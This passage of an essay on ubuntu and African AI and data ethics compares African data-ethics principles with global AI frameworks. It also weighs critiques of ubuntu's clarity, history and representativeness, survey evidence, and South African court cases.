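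The relational approach has a different weakness. Amugongo and colleagues say that relational trust rests on personal knowledge, reputation in the community and lived experience. The farmer has none of these for a company she has never heard of. The company could hire a friendly local representative who attended every funeral and meeting. People might come to trust him for good reasons, even though he had no say in how the model worked and could not keep his promises about it.

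A local institution can partly solve both problems if it has real power over the system. A hospital's doctors could compare the antibiotic software's advice with their own before the hospital relies on it. The contract could let the hospital see records of failures and suspend the software without the developer's permission. Amugongo and colleagues recommend having a way to return to the last stable version when an update makes a system worse. The speakers' council could require the same of the speech company. If an update made the model better with the town dialect but useless in the hills, the council could have the old version restored and withhold new recordings until the company fixed the problem.

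## The principles drawn from African traditions, compared with other frameworks

The speakers' council can get an old version restored only if it has a contract and recordings that the company needs. Such bargaining power is a larger theme in African data ethics than the philosophical debates about harmony and trust suggest. Barrett and colleagues drew six major and 19 minor principles from 50 documents (47, according to an appendix). Three of the major principles concern control over data, money and equipment.

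### The six major principles

Barrett and colleagues illustrate each major principle with a case from African data work, and each case points to a practice:

- Challenge power asymmetries: developers should use smaller datasets and less new hardware, because demand for computers helps to pay for violent and dangerous mining in the Democratic Republic of Congo.
- Assert data self-determination: Africans should run their own projects, as Masakhane does. This collective builds datasets and models for African languages, trains its own contributors and bans "parachute research", in which foreign researchers collect what they need and leave.
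- Invest in local data institutions and infrastructures: national statistics offices should work with other local bodies to train staff and improve data standards step by step, as Rwanda's does.
- Utilize communalist practices: data scientists should evaluate systems with communitarian theories, as Metz did when he argued against AI that maximizes utility.
- Center communities on the margins: local people should take part from the first idea for a system through to its maintenance.
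- Uphold the common good: partnerships should leave lasting capacity behind. When Rwanda's government and the German development agency GIZ built a chatbot about Covid-19 in Kinyarwanda, they also developed the country's ability to host and maintain such software.

The first principle covers three complaints about colonial power: that outsiders discount African thinking, that foreign companies take most of the benefit of African work, and that African researchers have to accept unfair partnerships to get computing power. Data & Society's *Toward Self-Determined AI Development in Africa* connects such complaints to the historian Walter Rodney and African socialists, who thought Africa could develop only by ending its dependence on richer countries. Only the fourth and sixth principles resemble the communal morality of Menkiti or Metz, and even the chatbot case is largely about infrastructure.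 Many theories of justice would support the fifth principle.

People can accept the first three principles without being communitarians. Iceland's government, for example, has paid for language technology because it fears that English will displace Icelandic on phones and computers. A small country that relies on foreign companies has reason to want its own data and engineers, whatever its people believe about personhood.

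Barrett and colleagues write that an ethical principle, unlike an operational procedure, is grounded in moral philosophy and applies in every context. By that test, investing in local data institutions is a policy, and the principle behind it is presumably justice. A country that already had plenty of data centres would have to pursue justice in some other way. The advice can be just as good as a policy, but much of the list describes what African data scientists need now, and those needs could change within a decade.

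The principles are most useful when a project satisfies one and fails another. BACE, a start-up whose software helps to investigate financial fraud in Ghana, collected images of local people to make its facial recognition work better on black users. An African company was correcting a bias against Africans, as the second principle recommends. Barrett and colleagues still ask whether local people were comfortable with a product that met banks' needs, and they point out that governments and firms use facial recognition for surveillance.

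Their own examples deserve the same scrutiny. Rwanda is the model in two of the six cases, but in the case about mining, foreign companies buy Congolese minerals through Rwanda to get around an American law on conflict minerals. The first principle also condemns authoritarian rule in Africa, and human rights groups have long accused Rwanda's government of it. A chatbot that brings medical advice to remote villages is a good thing, but the state that runs it could also learn who is ill and what worries them.

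### How much of the list other frameworks cover

Barrett and colleagues then checked which of the 19 minor principles appear in seven other frameworks. The CARE and FAIR principles for Indigenous data covered the most, at 13 (68%). The principles in *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) covered 11, as did *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), a survey of AI guidelines. Data feminism, "emancipatory" data science and a set of Central Asian principles covered ten each, and an Islamic virtue ethics for AI covered six.

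Two of the 19 principles appeared in all seven frameworks. The text of *African Data Ethics* says that all seven discuss consensus, but the totals in its appendix seem to show seven for reciprocity and only six for consensus. None of the frameworks made rural communities central. That is a serious omission for Africa, since more than half of sub-Saharan Africans live in rural areas.

The percentages can mislead because they measure only how much of the African list each framework covers. A framework with just five principles, all of them on the African list, would cover 26% of the list, while the list would cover 100% of the framework. Nobody calculated the second figure for any of the seven frameworks. Doing so might have revealed principles missing from the African list, perhaps what Floridi and colleagues call "capability caution", which concerns how powerful AI may become. The score for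 Jobin and colleagues is also hard to interpret, because they were describing 84 documents that disagree with each other, not proposing a framework.

The list depends heavily on one reader. Barrett began with an anthology, *The African Philosophy Reader*, searched databases for phrases such as "African AI ethics", asked other scholars for suggestions and followed citations. She practised on six documents, coded the whole set in two rounds and grouped the excerpts into themes. When the first round left gaps in several minor principles, she looked for more documents to fill them. This is a reasonable way to collect ideas, but it can't show how common they are, and another reader might have found 12 principles or 25. Barrett acknowledges that she is a Jamaican-American educated in the United States who reads only English, and that she may pass on misconceptions. She could have read work written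 in French, Portuguese, Swahili or Amharic only in translation.

The low score of the Islamic framework illustrates the problem. Hundreds of millions of Sub-Saharan Africans are Muslims, and many would name Islam before ubuntu as the source of their duties to other people. A list that overlaps so little with the Islamic framework probably represents the views of the people who wrote the documents better than those of the continent as a whole.

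### Harmony, consensus, collective action and the common good

Gwagwa and colleagues give a shorter list of four values they describe as characteristic of African ethical thinking: harmony, consensus, collective action and the common good. Consensus and the common good are also on the longer list, but none of the four concerns ownership, infrastructure or resistance to foreign power.

Gwagwa and colleagues also address colonialism, comparing the use of African data and Congolese cobalt in AI with the way earlier industrial revolutions used African resources. They treat this history as a reason to include Africans in AI ethics, whereas Barrett and colleagues turn it into principles. Gwagwa and colleagues want ubuntu to help people put the existing universal principles into practice, and suggest that communitarianism can serve as a virtue, a procedure and an outcome. Barrett and colleagues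 report that colonial history leads African data scientists to encourage setting Western perspectives aside. *Towards an Ethical AI Curriculum* calls ubuntu both a "complement" and a "corrective" to Western AI ethics. Ubuntu could complement the existing principles without changing them, but calling it a corrective requires showing that at least one of them is wrong.

An example from Gwagwa and colleagues reveals a weakness in a list of principles that omits power. To show how Africans welcomed Europeans into their communities, they cite Nehanda Charwe Nyakasikana, a Zimbabwean spirit medium known for promoting good relations with the settlers. The colonial authorities hanged her in 1898, after an uprising against their rule. Harmony requires both sides to take part, and when the stronger side does not, the weaker side needs some protection, which the longer list provides. But a community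 that had won control of its data under the first three principles would still need something like harmony and consensus to decide what to do with it.

### Comparison with the global lists

Jobin and colleagues found 84 sets of AI guidelines, 88% of them released after 2016. Organizations in the United States and Britain had issued 34, and no African or South American country had issued one independently. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84, and the same word often had different meanings in different documents.

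Floridi and colleagues compared six sets of principles, containing 47 in total. They concluded that the four principles of bioethics covered most of the 47, and they added only one more, explicability.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety, and accountability. The G20, which includes South Africa, adopted principles based on them in 2019.

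An African proposal can differ from these lists in content, priority or justification. If the content differs, a developer who followed the proposal would do different things from one who followed the lists. A difference in priority matters only when principles compete or money runs short. If only the justification differs, both developers would do the same thing for different reasons.

| Principle | What the global lists ask for | What the African proposals ask for | Main difference |
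|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Individuals make their own choices, and people stay in control of machines | Individuals also get help in choosing, and communities have a say | Content |
| Privacy | Individuals are protected from misuse of their personal information | Communities also have a say in what others infer about them | Content |
| Justice | Systems don't discriminate, and many people share the benefits | Those who gained from past exploitation also repair its effects, and Africans own more of the industry | Priority |
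| Transparency | Developers disclose how systems work and explain decisions | Developers also stay in contact with the community and answer to it | Priority |
| Beneficence | AI improves the well-being of people and the planet | AI also strengthens relationships, which matter in themselves | Justification, sometimes content |

Autonomy and privacy mean something different in the African proposals because these give a community a say. None of the OECD's five principles does this. Anyone who gives a community a say in a project has to find representatives, meet them and sometimes accept a refusal.

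On justice, other frameworks are closer to the African principles than critics often suggest. The OECD principles call for less economic and social inequality, and Jobin and colleagues counted redress and distribution as parts of justice. According to Gwagwa and colleagues, AI4People's principle of justice even includes using AI to correct past wrongs. But they object that a few rich countries still receive most of the wealth, so the principle needs instructions on how to include the people whose resources made AI possible.

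They also distinguish three groups that data serves badly: the "uncounted", who are in no database, the "unaccounted", who are only partly represented, and the "discounted", who are in the database but too poor for anyone to build products for them. A company can help the unaccounted by collecting better data, but the discounted need someone to build products for them at a loss, which a guideline about biased datasets won't bring about.

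Beneficence usually leads to the same action under global and African lists of principles. Both would justify software that detects tuberculosis, the global list because the software saves lives and the African list partly because it keeps families together. The lists differ on systems that help people while separating them, such as an AI tutor that teaches well but replaces teachers.

Comparing lists this way also makes it easy to leave out a value with no Western counterpart, such as reconciliation after a wrong, which may be the most interesting kind. Kroeze adapts a table in which Amugongo and colleagues pair five ubuntu values with Western ones: community good with beneficence, safeguarding humanity with non-maleficence, respect for others with autonomy, fairness with justice, and trust with transparency. The Western column is nearly the same as AI4People's five principles.

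### Whether "Western individualism" is a caricature

Western AI ethics does not seem to be mainly about individual choice. Jobin and colleagues found autonomy in only 34 of the 84 documents in their global review, although they counted consent, choice, liberty and empowerment as forms of it. They found beneficence, which for them included the common good, in 41. Floridi and colleagues note that the Asilomar principles, which grew out of a 2017 conference in California, and the British House of Lords both say that AI should serve the common good.

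Solidarity appeared in only six documents (7%), even when mentions of social security and cohesion were included. This supports the criticism that the guidelines neglect relationships more than the criticism that they overemphasize autonomy. The evidence is still indirect, because a word count can't show whether a document that mentions fairness means fairness to individuals or to communities.

Floridi and colleagues are less individualist than the usual description of Western ethics suggests. They treat the way people interact as one of four basic aspects of human dignity and flourishing, list societal cohesion among the main opportunities that AI offers, and call for solidarity between the generations that lose and gain from changes in work. However, they value cohesion mostly because problems such as climate change require people to cooperate. They also model a society on a single person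 when they compare its use of an algorithm to hold itself to a choice with a dieter's decision not to buy chocolate. Metz would say that living together as a "we" is valuable even when no such problem requires cooperation. The usual description is therefore partly right here, but the disagreement is about why cohesion matters.

Rights-based ethics also has an account of community. Article 29 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) says that everyone has duties to the community "in which alone the free and full development of his personality is possible". Read apart from the document's references to rights, this might be taken for a paraphrase of ubuntu. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka has argued since the 1980s that liberals should protect minority cultures, because people need a language and a culture to give them meaningful options. On this view, the 40,000 speakers could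 claim public support for their language without appealing to relational personhood. Kymlicka's argument is still based on individuals, since it protects the culture for the sake of its members' choices.

Exaggerated contrasts can also insult the tradition they are meant to honour. Kroeze's table lists "group thinking/consensus" under ubuntu ethics and "rational thinking" under Western ethics. Colonial officials drew a similar contrast. It also misrepresents Wiredu and Gyekye, who both give reasoning a central place.

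Kroeze also cites a claim that Western ethicists look for a single principle, while ubuntu is holistic. Yet bioethics has four principles, and Metz, on whom Kroeze relies, has spent much of his career looking for a single principle. Kroeze warns that the table exaggerates, and mentions a Western tradition that comes close to ubuntu, the "hacker ethic" of programmers who share their code and care about open access to information, though they reached these values through a belief in free speech and a dislike of authority.

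### What remains once other relational theories count

The frameworks compared with African proposals so far give relationships a small role. Several other traditions emphasize relationships, as ubuntu does, so any claim that ubuntu is distinctive must be tested against them too.

Feminist philosophers such as Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings developed care ethics in the 1980s. It starts from the fact that people depend on each other and focuses on how to respond to the needs of particular people. It covers much of what Metz calls solidarity but not what he calls identity, since a nurse can care well for a patient without sharing the patient's way of life. A care ethicist might therefore accept a company that met the speakers' needs without working with them, while Metz would not.

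Western communitarians also make the identity claim. In 1982 the American philosopher Michael Sandel argued against liberals, without drawing on an African source, that people do not choose all their attachments and that some are part of who they are. Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish philosopher, argued that people learn the virtues in communities with shared practices. This comes close to the achievement claim, though he did not say that people who fail to learn them are less than persons.

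Confucian ethics is the closest of these frameworks to ubuntu. Its central virtue, *ren*, is usually translated as "humaneness" and is closely related to the Chinese word for a human being, much as "ubuntu" is related to *umuntu*. Confucians hold that people cultivate *ren* through their relationships, beginning with the family. They also value harmony, which the *Analects* distinguishes from sameness. Barrett and colleagues mention Confucian ideas of social harmony and collective responsibility as another resource for data ethics.

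The two traditions differ more over who decides. Confucian harmony has traditionally depended on unequal roles, such as ruler and subject or father and son, so a wise official could in principle divide the recording hours among three dialects after hearing from each. Under Wiredu's method, the hill speakers would have to accept the division themselves. But many African communities also defer to chiefs and elders, so the gap is smaller in a fairer comparison, which would set Confucian practice against African practice or one ideal against the other.

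Indigenous data governance is the most important comparison for practical purposes. Indigenous scholars and activists published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019 to balance the FAIR principles (data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable), which don't address who loses when data are easy to reuse. CARE covers more of the African list than any other framework does. Settlers and colonial governments dispossessed Indigenous peoples as well as Africans, so the overlap may come as much from similar histories as from similar moral values. Kroeze also sees likenesses in values, citing North American Indigenous writers who want managers to think more collectively.

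CARE has a firm basis in rights because the United Nations recognized Indigenous peoples' right to self-determination in 2007. That basis makes it less useful in much of Africa, where people disagree about who is Indigenous. Some governments say that all Africans are, while activists and African human rights bodies mostly use the word for marginalized groups such as the San of Southern Africa, whose organizations issued a research code in 2017. Under the narrower definition, a farming people of several million may not qualify even if it has lost just as much control over its data. Ubuntu could support that people's claims whether or not it counts as Indigenous.

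None of the parts of ubuntu is unique to it, and Gwagwa and colleagues acknowledge this about its relational approach. They defend using the approach partly for its practical and symbolic value in including Africans, which addresses the complaint of exclusion but not the philosophical question. Still, an idea doesn't have to be unique to be true. Feminist, Confucian, Indigenous and African thinkers have all come to object to an ethics of separate individuals, which is some evidence that the objection is sound, though weaker than it looks because many of them have read each other.

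Kroeze uses a test from the business ethicist Taylor that helps to show what the combination adds. Taylor asks whether an action promotes cohesion among the parties, whether it promotes or acknowledges reciprocal value between them, whether it damages their relationships and whether it devalues any of them. If the speech company discussed earlier harms nobody, a Kantian would ask mainly whether it devalued anyone, and could find that it had not. A care ethicist would look for unmet needs and damaged relationships, and might find none. Kymlicka would check that the language was still thriving. Under CARE, the company would be in the wrong because the speakers never gave it authority to use something of theirs.

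The company also does badly on Taylor's questions, but here because it did nothing to bring the parties together and acknowledged what it had received from 300 people while ignoring the rest. The remedy also differs. Under CARE, the company could ask the speakers' representatives for permission, accept their conditions, pay what they asked and end its involvement there. Under a theory of harmony, it would have to work with them, report back and keep treating the model as partly theirs.

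Few other frameworks would require that continuing relationship, and it may be more than the speakers want. Some have farms and shops to run and would rather have a fair licence fee than another meeting with the company. A company that insisted on the relationship could become a burden, or use its friendly visits to collect more data. It is better to give the speakers authority first and let them decide how much of a relationship to have. That puts CARE's principle of authority before harmony, at least when one party is a company that can leave at any time.

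## Whether ubuntu is clear enough and shared enough to guide AI ethics

The speakers could also ask why anyone should judge the company by ubuntu. The word may be as foreign to them as "liberalism" if they live in Senegal or Chad. In South Africa, they may know the word well but disagree with the philosophers about what it means.

Yilma objects that ubuntu has no definite set of principles, does not tell a developer what to do, and does not represent a continent of 55 states. The first two objections are about clarity and the third is about how widely ubuntu is shared. These are separate problems, since an ethic can be clear without being widely shared, and vice versa.

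### Whether ubuntu has definite principles

Yilma finds the existing lists of ubuntu's principles too generic. Gwagwa and colleagues, for example, mention solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights listed ubuntu next to "communitarian ethos", although ubuntu is itself communitarian. It also listed freedom from domination and discrimination, which human rights law already protects everywhere.

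Yilma's objection confuses vagueness with lack of uniqueness. He defines African ethical perspectives as values unique to communities on the continent, which excludes any principle that others share, however precise it is. A ban on racial discrimination, for example, is no vaguer because people outside Africa also accept it.

The objection that ubuntu is vague is stronger, but it also applies to the usual principles of AI ethics. "Fairness" in lending has at least three definitions, which a bank often can't satisfy at once. People appeal to "dignity" to argue both for and against assisted dying. Philosophers have developed theories to make fairness and dignity more precise, and some have done the same for ubuntu. Metz's theory of harmony is definite enough for critics to find counterexamples to it. Philosophers often describe justice as "essentially contested", meaning that scholars never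 agree on its core meaning. Molefe and Muade, whose own theory of ubuntu centres on good character, admit that ubuntu may be contested in the same way, because others base it on welfare, vitality or communal relationships.

Yilma's objection would be stronger if it said that ubuntu has too many sets of principles. A promise to respect ubuntu commits policymakers to very little until they say which theory they mean. Fairness has also had longer to develop, with decades of discrimination cases and a stock of formulas. Ubuntu can be made as clear as fairness, but nobody has yet done so for most AI systems.

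### Whether it tells a developer what to do

Yilma accepts that engineers can build African values into technology, but he thinks ubuntu is too generic for value-sensitive design, the best-known method of doing this. The method requires values with clear content, and he can't see how a developer would get from "a person is a person through others" to a design.

Nobody gets from "fairness" to a design in one step either. In both cases someone has to turn the value into a norm and the norm into a requirement. For the speech model, the steps might be:

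1. Value: the company should respect every speaker's capacity for community.
2. Norm: it should not improve the model for some speakers by shutting others out of the shared project.
3. Requirement: before each update, engineers test the model on the town, river and hill dialects separately. If the error rate for any dialect rises by more than two percentage points, they hold the update back unless the speakers' council agrees to it.

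An engineer could follow the requirement without having heard of ubuntu. However, someone who started from Molefe and Muade's theory might write a norm about the character of the company's staff and end up with a training course instead of a test. Even Metz's own theories can conflict. His 2007 principle might let a moderator hide the widow's angry post about her land, while his 2022 theory would not. Yilma is therefore right that telling a developer to "apply ubuntu" is useless. Telling them to apply a particular theory of it, with the steps written out, is about as useful as telling them to be fair.

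### How the meaning of the word changed

Yilma also complains that the meaning of ubuntu keeps changing. The best evidence for this comes from *Ubuntu and Restorative Justice* (Gade, 2013), which used Google Books to find 31 texts from before 1950 containing the word. Writers in this period seem always to have meant a human quality, which they translated as "human nature", "goodness of nature" or "virtue".

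Later writers gave ubuntu broader meanings. In 1963 the South African writer Jordan Kush Ngubane described it as a code that amounted to a philosophy of life. The Samkanges published the first book specifically about ubuntu in 1980, as white minority rule was ending in Zimbabwe. They presented ubuntu as the country's own political philosophy and drew policies from it, including forming a government of national unity, protecting communal land and using people's fear of aggrieved spirits to prevent murder.

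The earliest text Gade found that explains ubuntu by the Nguni saying dates from 1992 and concerns the humiliation of black passengers in South African taxis. A year later, South Africa's interim constitution declared "a need for ubuntu" without defining it, and many writers then offered definitions. The 1993 edition of Augustine Shutte's *Philosophy for Africa* discussed the saying at length, but Gade found the word "ubuntu" in only one sentence. In a new foreword for the 1995 American edition, Shutte presented it as a book about ubuntu. He later told Gade that he couldn't remember where he had first heard the word. Google Books recorded 96 uses of the word in 1990 and 12,600 in 2009.

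Gade compares the revival of ubuntu to Nyerere's ujamaa. Both are "narratives of return", which describe a harmonious precolonial past, a decline under foreign rule and a recovery through traditional values.

A search of printed books can't show what people said to each other, and many of the early texts were by missionaries and other outsiders. Zulu speakers may have connected ubuntu with the saying long before anyone did so in print. The date is also provisional. When Gade first published these findings in 2011, he knew of no example before 1993. But his work means that nobody should present the philosophy of ubuntu as demonstrably ancient.

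### Whether a reconstructed tradition is a worse basis for ethics

Molefe and Muade read Praeg as holding that colonialism destroyed the original ubuntu and that people now interpret what is left through foreign ideas, such as Christian love in Tutu's case and analytic philosophy in Metz's. Molefe and Muade consider this exaggerated. *Ubuntu and the globalisation of Southern African thought and society* takes a position in between, describing ubuntu philosophy as a modern reconstruction, from the outside, of ideas that do inform village and family life. It argues that this philosophy can still be useful in Southern African cities.

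The merit of an ethical theory depends on the arguments for it, not on its age. The four principles of biomedical ethics date from the 1970s, and few people think their recency counts against them.

Ubuntu's age does matter for some claims, however. If the speakers have for generations required visitors to consult their elders, the company should expect them to want the same now, whereas a theory that a philosopher published in 2007 gives it no reason to expect this. Falsely claiming that an idea is ancient can also protect a policy from criticism, because it makes opponents look disloyal to their ancestors. And if academics trained in Western philosophy do most of the reconstructing of ubuntu, using it does less to remedy the exclusion of African voices, even if the resulting theory is sound.

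### The dispute over "the end of ubuntu"

Matolino and Kwindingwi (2013), in *The end of ubuntu*, argued that the revival of ubuntu was a project of South Africa's new black elite, meant to restore the dignity of the black majority and create a common black identity. Leaders elsewhere in Africa had tried similar projects after independence, and they said these always failed. They also argued that ubuntu no longer fits the society it is supposed to guide, because it depended on "undifferentiated, small and tight-knit communities", which industrialisation has largely destroyed.

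Metz (2014), in *Just the beginning for ubuntu*, agrees that politicians often use ubuntu as a narrative of return, and that such narratives tend to silence other views about how to be African. But he argues that misuse does not refute a theory, just as Social Darwinism does not refute evolution. He adds that if philosophers don't influence politicians, their work on ubuntu does no harm, and if they do, they can use that work to criticise the misuse.

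This leaves out the possibility that politicians borrow the prestige of academic work without reading it. A technology company could do the same by quoting the saying on its website. Metz replies that philosophers might still have reason to continue if such effects were small and the theory good enough.

Metz answers the argument about small communities in three ways. First, ubuntu has always included hospitality to strangers, so it was never only for people who know each other well. Second, impersonal institutions can serve ubuntu. A clerk who applies the same rules to everyone isn't sharing a way of life with them, but a state needs standard procedures to care for millions of people, and it would treat its citizens worse if it let clerks favour the people they liked. Third, modern societies could share much more than they do now. In the custom of *letsema*, neighbours move from farm to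 farm to bring in each other's harvests. Metz suggests that a government could similarly organise builders, book donors and retired volunteers to create school libraries. He also imagines a dozen or so homes around a shared play area, where the parents would meet every two weeks.

These examples show that people can practise ubuntu in a city, but not that many will. In a village, a man who never helps with the harvest may get no help with his own, but in Johannesburg he can buy his food and ignore his neighbours. The argument about clerks also makes the theory less distinctive, because if impartial rules express ubuntu whenever they help people, a well-run liberal welfare state already has a good deal of it.

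Matolino replied to Metz in *A response to Metz's reply on the end of ubuntu* (2015) and has since broadened his criticism of ubuntu. In *Ubuntu and Violence* (2025), he points out that more than 60 people are murdered in South Africa every day, and that in 2012 the police shot dead 34 protesting mineworkers. He argues that ubuntu promises too much and offers no way to deal with societies this damaged. Its advocates assume that people want to be reconciled, he says, and need to explain what would make reconciliation possible.

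Violence in South Africa does not refute ubuntu, just as Europe's wars did not refute Christian ethics. But it is a good reason not to rely on people following ubuntu because it is their culture. The speech company's contract with the council should therefore include penalties, even if both sides say they value harmony.

Molefe and Muade answer Matolino and Kwindingwi's call for the end of ubuntu by asking what should end. They find it odd to call for the end of a moral theory, and odder to call for the end of virtues such as kindness, which people value in every culture. Their objection to the word "end" is fair, but it defends ubuntu by appealing to values it shares with every other ethic. Matolino and Kwindingwi could reply that they want governments to stop using the label and have no objection to kindness.

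### What makes an ethic African

Yilma's objection about representation depends on what "African" means. An ethic might count as African because it began in Africa, because people there accept it today, or because it reflects features that stand out in the region. Metz takes the last view. In passages Yilma quotes, Metz looks for features that have recurred in many Sub-Saharan societies over a long time, and less often elsewhere. He adds that an ethic can be more or less African, depending on how much these features inform it.

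| Test | What it includes | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Origin in Africa | Ubuntu, Akan ethics, ancient Egyptian ideas, and the theology of Augustine, who was born in what is now Algeria | Islam, however many Africans practise it |
| Acceptance in Africa today | Islam, Christianity and human rights, in North Africa as well as further south | Ubuntu in places where few people know it, and customs that have died out |
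| Features salient in the region (Metz) | Ubuntu and similar Sub-Saharan traditions, to varying degrees | North African traditions, rare local ones, and values equally common everywhere |

Metz's test suits a philosopher looking for what is interesting in a body of thought much better than it suits the African Union, because Yilma estimates that it leaves out about a dozen of the Union's members. Metz contrasts "indigenous black peoples" with people of Arab descent in the north, which also leaves no clear place for the Amazigh (Berbers), who lived in North Africa before the Arabs came. If policymakers called ubuntu "the African view" of AI, Moroccans and Egyptians could complain of the same exclusion that led people to propose ubuntu. One scholar has suggested that ubuntu may descend from the ancient Egyptian idea of *ma'at*, but Yilma regards such claims as marginal, and an ancient link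 would be weak evidence about Egyptians today.

Yilma goes too far, though, in doubting that ubuntu is an African value at all. An ethic that comes from one part of Africa is still African, even if it doesn't represent all Africans. Kant's ethics is European in the same sense. An ethic can also be useful to people it doesn't represent. For example, a Moroccan developer who finds Metz's arguments convincing can apply them in her own work.

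Rules for the whole continent need to be representative, but that depends on who agrees to them. A rule based on ubuntu that all 55 states negotiated and adopted would represent them better than one that experts derived from the most widespread proverb. Yilma's own proposal for a plural African AI ethics, defined by African institutions, fits this view.

### How widely people hold communal values

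Metz guesses that a poll of South Africans, or of academics there, would favour ubuntu. The most direct evidence is less encouraging. It comes from Afrobarometer, a research network that surveys public opinion in more than 30 African countries. In 2002 Afrobarometer asked 2,400 people in South Africa to choose between the statement that each person should put the community's well-being ahead of their own interests and the statement that everybody should be free to pursue what is best for themselves.

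| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Community first, very strongly | 9.6% |
| Community first | 21.9% |
| Individual freedom | 39.4% |
| Individual freedom, very strongly | 21.8% |
| Neither | 4.6% |
| Don't know | 2.6% |

About 61% chose individual freedom and 32% chose the community. These percentages come from raw counts of respondents, not estimates for the whole population, and are more than 20 years old. They also combine South Africans of all backgrounds, so they can't show what people raised with ubuntu think.

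The wording is also a problem. Someone can believe that people ought to help their community but that nobody should force them to, which is roughly Metz's position on the hermit. That person could honestly choose either statement, while Gyekye's moderate communitarianism fits neither.

The same round of surveys covered other countries. Bratton, Logan and colleagues (2004), in *Afrobarometer Round 2*, summarised the results from 15 of them, none in North Africa, by saying that Africans value equality but also show "an emergent individualism".

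Afrobarometer's *Demand for civic space holds strong across Africa as supply wanes* (2026) reports that 64% of people across 38 countries think citizens should be able to join any organisation they like, while 32% would let the government ban organisations that oppose its policies. Support for free association ranges from 88% in Mauritius to 29% in Sierra Leone and Tanzania, which is a reason to be wary of general statements about what Africans think of rights. These figures don't measure communalism, however, since joining a burial society or a farmers' cooperative is itself communal.

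Yilma cites attacks on African migrants in South Africa as a sign that ubuntu is not mainstream there. Of the nationalities Afrobarometer surveyed in 2014–15, South Africans were among the least tolerant of immigrants. People may fail to live by a value they hold, but they may also think it applies only to their own group. Gade's interviews with South Africans of African descent suggest that some do. Some interviewees counted every human being as a person, while others counted only black people, or only those who behave well. People who endorse ubuntu could therefore disagree about whom a data law should protect.

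The evidence is limited, and none of these surveys covered data. A better survey would present specific cases to people in several countries, including North African ones. Researchers could ask, for instance, whether elders may stop a willing man from joining a genetic study, and whether a company that has paid 300 speakers owes anything to their neighbours. Until somebody runs such a survey, claims that Africans do or don't want communal data rules are mostly guesses.

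### When ubuntu changes the analysis

Even if ubuntu is clear and popular, people can mention it without using it to guide AI ethics. In the seminar abstract *Ubuntu in AI Ethics*, Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh, a researcher at the University of Cape Town, warns that debates on AI often reduce Africa's contribution to a single mention of ubuntu, which risks tokenism.

In an essay for Afrika Techno Policy, Nyamnjoh describes how writers usually invoke ubuntu. They set out a problem such as bias or data colonialism, introduce ubuntu as a counterpoint, say that it promotes care and solidarity, and take the argument no further. He proposes asking whether ubuntu changes what is at stake, whether it leads to different reasoning, duties or forms of governance, and whether it challenges the authority of the dominant frameworks.

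He thinks it makes a real contribution to the criticism of individual consent, to feminist revisions of ubuntu itself, and to environmental ethics. His environmental example is Mensah and van Wynsberghe's discussion of "ethical dumping", the practice of putting data extraction and electronic waste sites in African countries because regulation there is weak. The usual complaint is that the rules are inadequate or that nobody obtained proper consent. On their view of ubuntu, dumping also breaks a relationship that includes ancestors, future generations and the natural world.

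This could change what a company has to do. Suppose it buys a legal disposal site for its old servers, and the few families who live nearby agree and receive good compensation. A regulator might be satisfied, but Mensah and van Wynsberghe could still object that the company has passed the burden of its products on to people who will live there in 50 years, and that it should take the servers back. An environmentalist who had never heard of ubuntu might make the same objection on behalf of future generations, but not ancestors. The appeal to ancestors depends on religious beliefs that many Africans don't share, and Molefe and Muade leave those beliefs out of their secular version. Nyamnjoh also notes that the proposal gives little detail on procedures or policy tools.

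A simple way to apply his questions is to delete the word "ubuntu" from a document and check what else would have to change. If the speech company quotes the saying on the first page of its ethics policy but then relies on individual consent forms, the rest of the policy can stay the same. If the policy gives the speakers' council a veto because the language belongs to a community, the company would have to find another reason for the veto or drop it.

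Nyamnjoh's question about challenging dominant frameworks seems too demanding as a test for every use of ubuntu, because ubuntu can agree with a Western theory without being a token. For example, a lender who threatens a borrower's family acts wrongly under both ubuntu and liberalism. Someone who condemns the lender for damaging the borrower's relationships has given a real reason, and it may persuade people who care little about privacy as an individual right.

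## Where ubuntu has entered law and AI policy

Ubuntu entered South African law more than 25 years before scholars proposed it for AI. A law or policy may use ubuntu to impose a duty, grant a right or set up an institution, or may only mention it in a preamble. South African judges have used it mainly to interpret existing rights, and most AI policies have given it a smaller role.

### In South African courts

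South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 mentioned ubuntu once, in a closing passage that declared a need for ubuntu "but not for victimisation". The next sentence promised amnesty for political crimes. In 1996 the Constitutional Court relied on this passage to uphold a law that stopped victims' families, including the family of the activist Steve Biko, from suing people who had received amnesty. The families lost their right to sue because of the promise of amnesty, not the mention of ubuntu. Yilma also cites later research by Gade that found ubuntu played no significant role in the truth and reconciliation process.

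Ubuntu had more influence in *S v Makwanyane* (1995), in which the Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty for murder. The lead judgment relied on the rights to life and dignity and the ban on cruel punishment. Several of the 11 judges also discussed ubuntu, mostly to answer the argument that murderers deserve to die. Justice Pius Langa wrote that under ubuntu, each person is entitled to "unconditional respect" from the community. On this reading, a murderer keeps full moral status even if he has failed to become a person in Menkiti's sense.

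The court would probably have reached the same result without ubuntu, since the three rights were enough. But the case shows that a communal value can protect an individual from the community. Many South Africans supported the death penalty, and the court held that public opinion could not decide the matter.

The final constitution of 1996 does not mention ubuntu, which Yilma takes as a sign that it matters less in southern Africa than its advocates suppose. But the courts have continued to use it. The constitution requires them to interpret rights in light of the values of an open and democratic society, and they count ubuntu among those values.

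In 2004, South Africa's Constitutional Court refused to let Port Elizabeth evict 68 people from shacks on private land, partly because the municipality had made little effort to listen to them. Justice Albie Sachs wrote that ubuntu combines individual rights with a communitarian philosophy. In 2008 the court required Johannesburg to engage meaningfully with more than 400 people before evicting them from unsafe buildings. The city had to talk to the people affected before it acted, and a court could check whether it had. This duty rested mainly on the right to housing, but it resembles what many writers on ubuntu want from technology companies.

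Ubuntu has had less effect on remedies. In a 2006 case, a mayor appealed against an order to pay R110,000 for defaming a colleague. Two judges argued that ubuntu favoured an apology over a large payment, but the majority left the award unchanged.

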